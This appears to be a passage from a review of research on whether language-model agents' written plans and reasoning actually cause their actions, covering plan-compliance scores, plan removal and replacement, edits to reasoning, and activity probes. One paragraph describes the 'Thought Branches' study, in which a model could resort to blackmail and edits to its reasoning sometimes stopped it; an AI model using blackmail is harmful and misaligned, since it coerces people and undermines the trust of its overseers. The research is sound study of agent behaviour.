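An agent sometimes has good reason to depart from its plan. If the potato isn't in the fridge, the agent should look elsewhere, as a planner would, but the program would probably count this as not following the plan. To distinguish revising a plan from ignoring it, researchers have to check whether the agent had just learned something that made the plan worse.

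Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that control how the model carries out its plan, for example by giving it one subgoal at a time. DeepSeek-V4's success rose from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% in SWE-bench Verified. The program that reached 92% had extra attempts, because it carried out several plans and picked the best result. The researchers then gave an agent without a written plan three attempts and chose the best in the same way. Its success in ALFWorld was still 12 to 38 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Controlling how a model carries out its plan can therefore help, but the improvement is not evidence that the model would keep to a plan by itself.

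Another language model rated the quality of the plans from 0 to 3, but its ratings predicted success poorly. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84 and succeeded about 48% of the time, while its plans for the program with several attempts averaged 2.53 and succeeded about 91% of the time.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, use a more forgiving measure. They studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system for fixing software, with four language models. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Their score for following it is

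compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and order is the largest share of planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan or the run, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that reproduces the bug before finding the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is about 0.91, but it would fail a test that required the exact order.

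### Removing or replacing a plan

Even if an agent follows its plan perfectly, the plan may not have guided it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still mostly worked through the standard phases, and GPT-5 mini did most of them but often skipped reproducing the bug, probably because the models had learned to work this way in training. When a new plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first.

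The written plan still had some influence. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it and more when it was repeated every five steps. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini also reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase than with no plan at all. These changes in behavior are more informative than changes in the number of bugs fixed, which can have other causes. For example, leaving out the reproduction phase made DeepSeek-R1 write many commands in the wrong format, which ended its runs early.

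Removing a plan can also hide its influence. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) studied situations where an agent could start by looking up either of two useful pieces of information, A or B. In simulated customer service for a shop, GPT-5.6 Luna received a plan that put A first, a matching plan that put B first, or no plan.

| Plan | Runs in which the agent looked up A first |
|---|---|
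| A first | 90.9% |
| None | 84.9% |
| B first | 0.3% |

Removing the A-first plan changed the agent's choice by only 6 percentage points, but replacing it with the B-first plan changed it by almost 91. If p(A) is the chance of looking up A first, the two effects are related by

p(A | A plan) − p(A | B plan) = [p(A | A plan) − p(A | no plan)] + [p(A | no plan) − p(A | B plan)]

In this case, 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6. The agent usually started with A even without a plan, so the A-first plan could change little. Li and colleagues use the term "default trap" for the risk of mistaking this for weak influence. In another experiment, they reversed the list of a customer's orders. Without a plan, Luna's rate of choosing A first fell from 97% to 0%, but Luna still followed either plan every time.

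Researchers should therefore test a plan by replacing it with a different one as well as by removing it. But Li and colleagues supplied the plans in the agents' instructions, and a single sentence about which item to look up first was often about as effective as a whole plan. The experiment shows that the agents followed an instruction about what to look up first, but not that they used a sequence they had worked out themselves.

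### Changing what the agent has written

Researchers can test whether an agent's own text guides its actions by changing that text just before the agent acts. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work this out from earlier messages.

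When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 23% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first. Rows of dots, reasoning from an unrelated episode and an accurate table of the locks did not give the same benefit. The researchers also inserted reasoning written for a history in which one file's lock was different, and the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. This is strong evidence that the content of the reasoning caused the action. However, much of the reasoning in this task is about the current state of the locks, which is only one part of planning.

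Older text can mislead an agent. In one test, an earlier note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when researchers removed them. With the notes in place, fresh reasoning reduced the number of mistakes from 31 to 21. A plan written at the start of a task could cause similar mistakes if the agent doesn't reconsider it.

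The timing of a change also matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that transplanting reasoning from one run into another made the agent favour the action that went with that reasoning, but that changes to the text had less effect once the agent strongly preferred an action. Text written after that point may only describe a choice the agent has already made.

If an edit has no effect, the original text may still have mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested a model in scenarios where it could resort to blackmail. Handwritten edits to the model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it did so, perhaps because the model may treat an inserted sentence as a mistake and correct it. When the model wrote a different version of a passage itself, the effects were much larger, and for some passages the blackmail stopped entirely.

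In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how long a plan affects a model's internal activity. They replayed the same household task with and without the messages containing the plan, and compared the model's activity before each action. They calculated the difference as 1 − cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are the two activity vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

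The model may still have retained its plan, because its later messages repeated parts of it, and the version without the plan also contained those messages. In Qwen3, the difference grew over time. In a separate test, the Llama model completed 57% of its tasks with the full history and 22% when it kept only its basic instructions and the latest four messages. Keeping the plan as well didn't help (21%), so the agent also needed information from its other messages.

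### Values that an agent represents but doesn't use

An agent may also have information about which action is better and still choose a worse one. In November 2026, Luo, Pan and colleagues tested this in *Represented but Not Used* with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the agent crossed a five-by-five grid and could see obstacles only in neighbouring squares. In the other, it shopped on a simulated website.

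The researchers trained probes to read the relative values of the available actions from the models' activity. In the grid, an action's value depended on the remaining distance to the goal, given the obstacles found so far. In the shop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 simulated continuations after the click.

| Task | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
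|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| Shopping | 40–44% | 8–13% |

In the grid, the probe did well even where the agent had to go around an obstacle and a simple measure of distance would have given the wrong direction, so it was using more than the direction of the goal. But a probe can combine information that the model stores separately and never combines itself, so the probe's success doesn't prove that the model compared the actions and then failed to use the result.

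Luo and colleagues next tried to make the agents choose the actions that the probe favoured. Changing the activity along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. They got better results by learning how the activity normally changes when the values change, for example when a free square becomes blocked, and then adding that change. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success in the grid from 14% to 30% and improved results for every model on both tasks. The agents' choices can therefore respond to this kind of activity. However, the researchers' controller chose which action to favour, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents were using these values by themselves.

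A similar gap appeared in the chess puzzles where Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but the full network chose another. A bad choice is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacked the information to make a better one. The agents here wrote only an action at each step, so the results don't show whether written reasoning would have closed the gap.

### Separating planning from retrying

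*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes scoring agents from 0 to 1 on five criteria, each paired with a controlled change to a task.

| Criterion | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Relevant and irrelevant details of the task |
| Temporal continuity | Earlier facts, so that they conflict with later ones |
| Multimodal coordination | Which tools or kinds of input are available |
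| Adaptive interaction | Tool results, by adding different kinds of error |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Difficulty, including tasks with no solution |

Planning falls under adaptive interaction. Upreti and colleagues classify an agent's behaviour as model-free if the agent repeats the same call after an error, and as model-based if the agent identifies the kind of error and changes strategy. One possible score is how often the agent switches to a different approach after one fails.

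This score separates an agent that keeps repeating itself from one that doesn't, but it doesn't show whether either one plans. An agent that picked another tool at random after every error would get full marks, as would one with a fixed response to each kind of error, such as correcting a badly written request or changing tools when the first lacks a needed function. An agent with cached values would also switch eventually, because repeated failures would lower the value of its first choice. A planner, however, might lose marks for sensibly retrying after a temporary fault. Upreti and colleagues leave building a working benchmark to future research, so no results yet show how often these problems would arise.

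A stricter test would make the right response depend on a later step. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel and then claim the cost from an employer that accepts only itemised invoices. Its usual booking tool fails. Two other tools can book the room, but only one issues itemised invoices. The task doesn't mention invoices, so the agent has to find the employer's rule and connect it to the choice of tool. A planner should choose the right tool before trying either, while an agent that just switches tools after an error would be right about half the time.

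The tester should vary which tool issues the invoices between trials, and in some trials remove the employer's rule and make the other tool cheaper. If the agent writes a plan, the tester can also have it rewrite the part about invoices until that part favours the other tool. If the agent then chooses that tool, the written plan helped determine the action.
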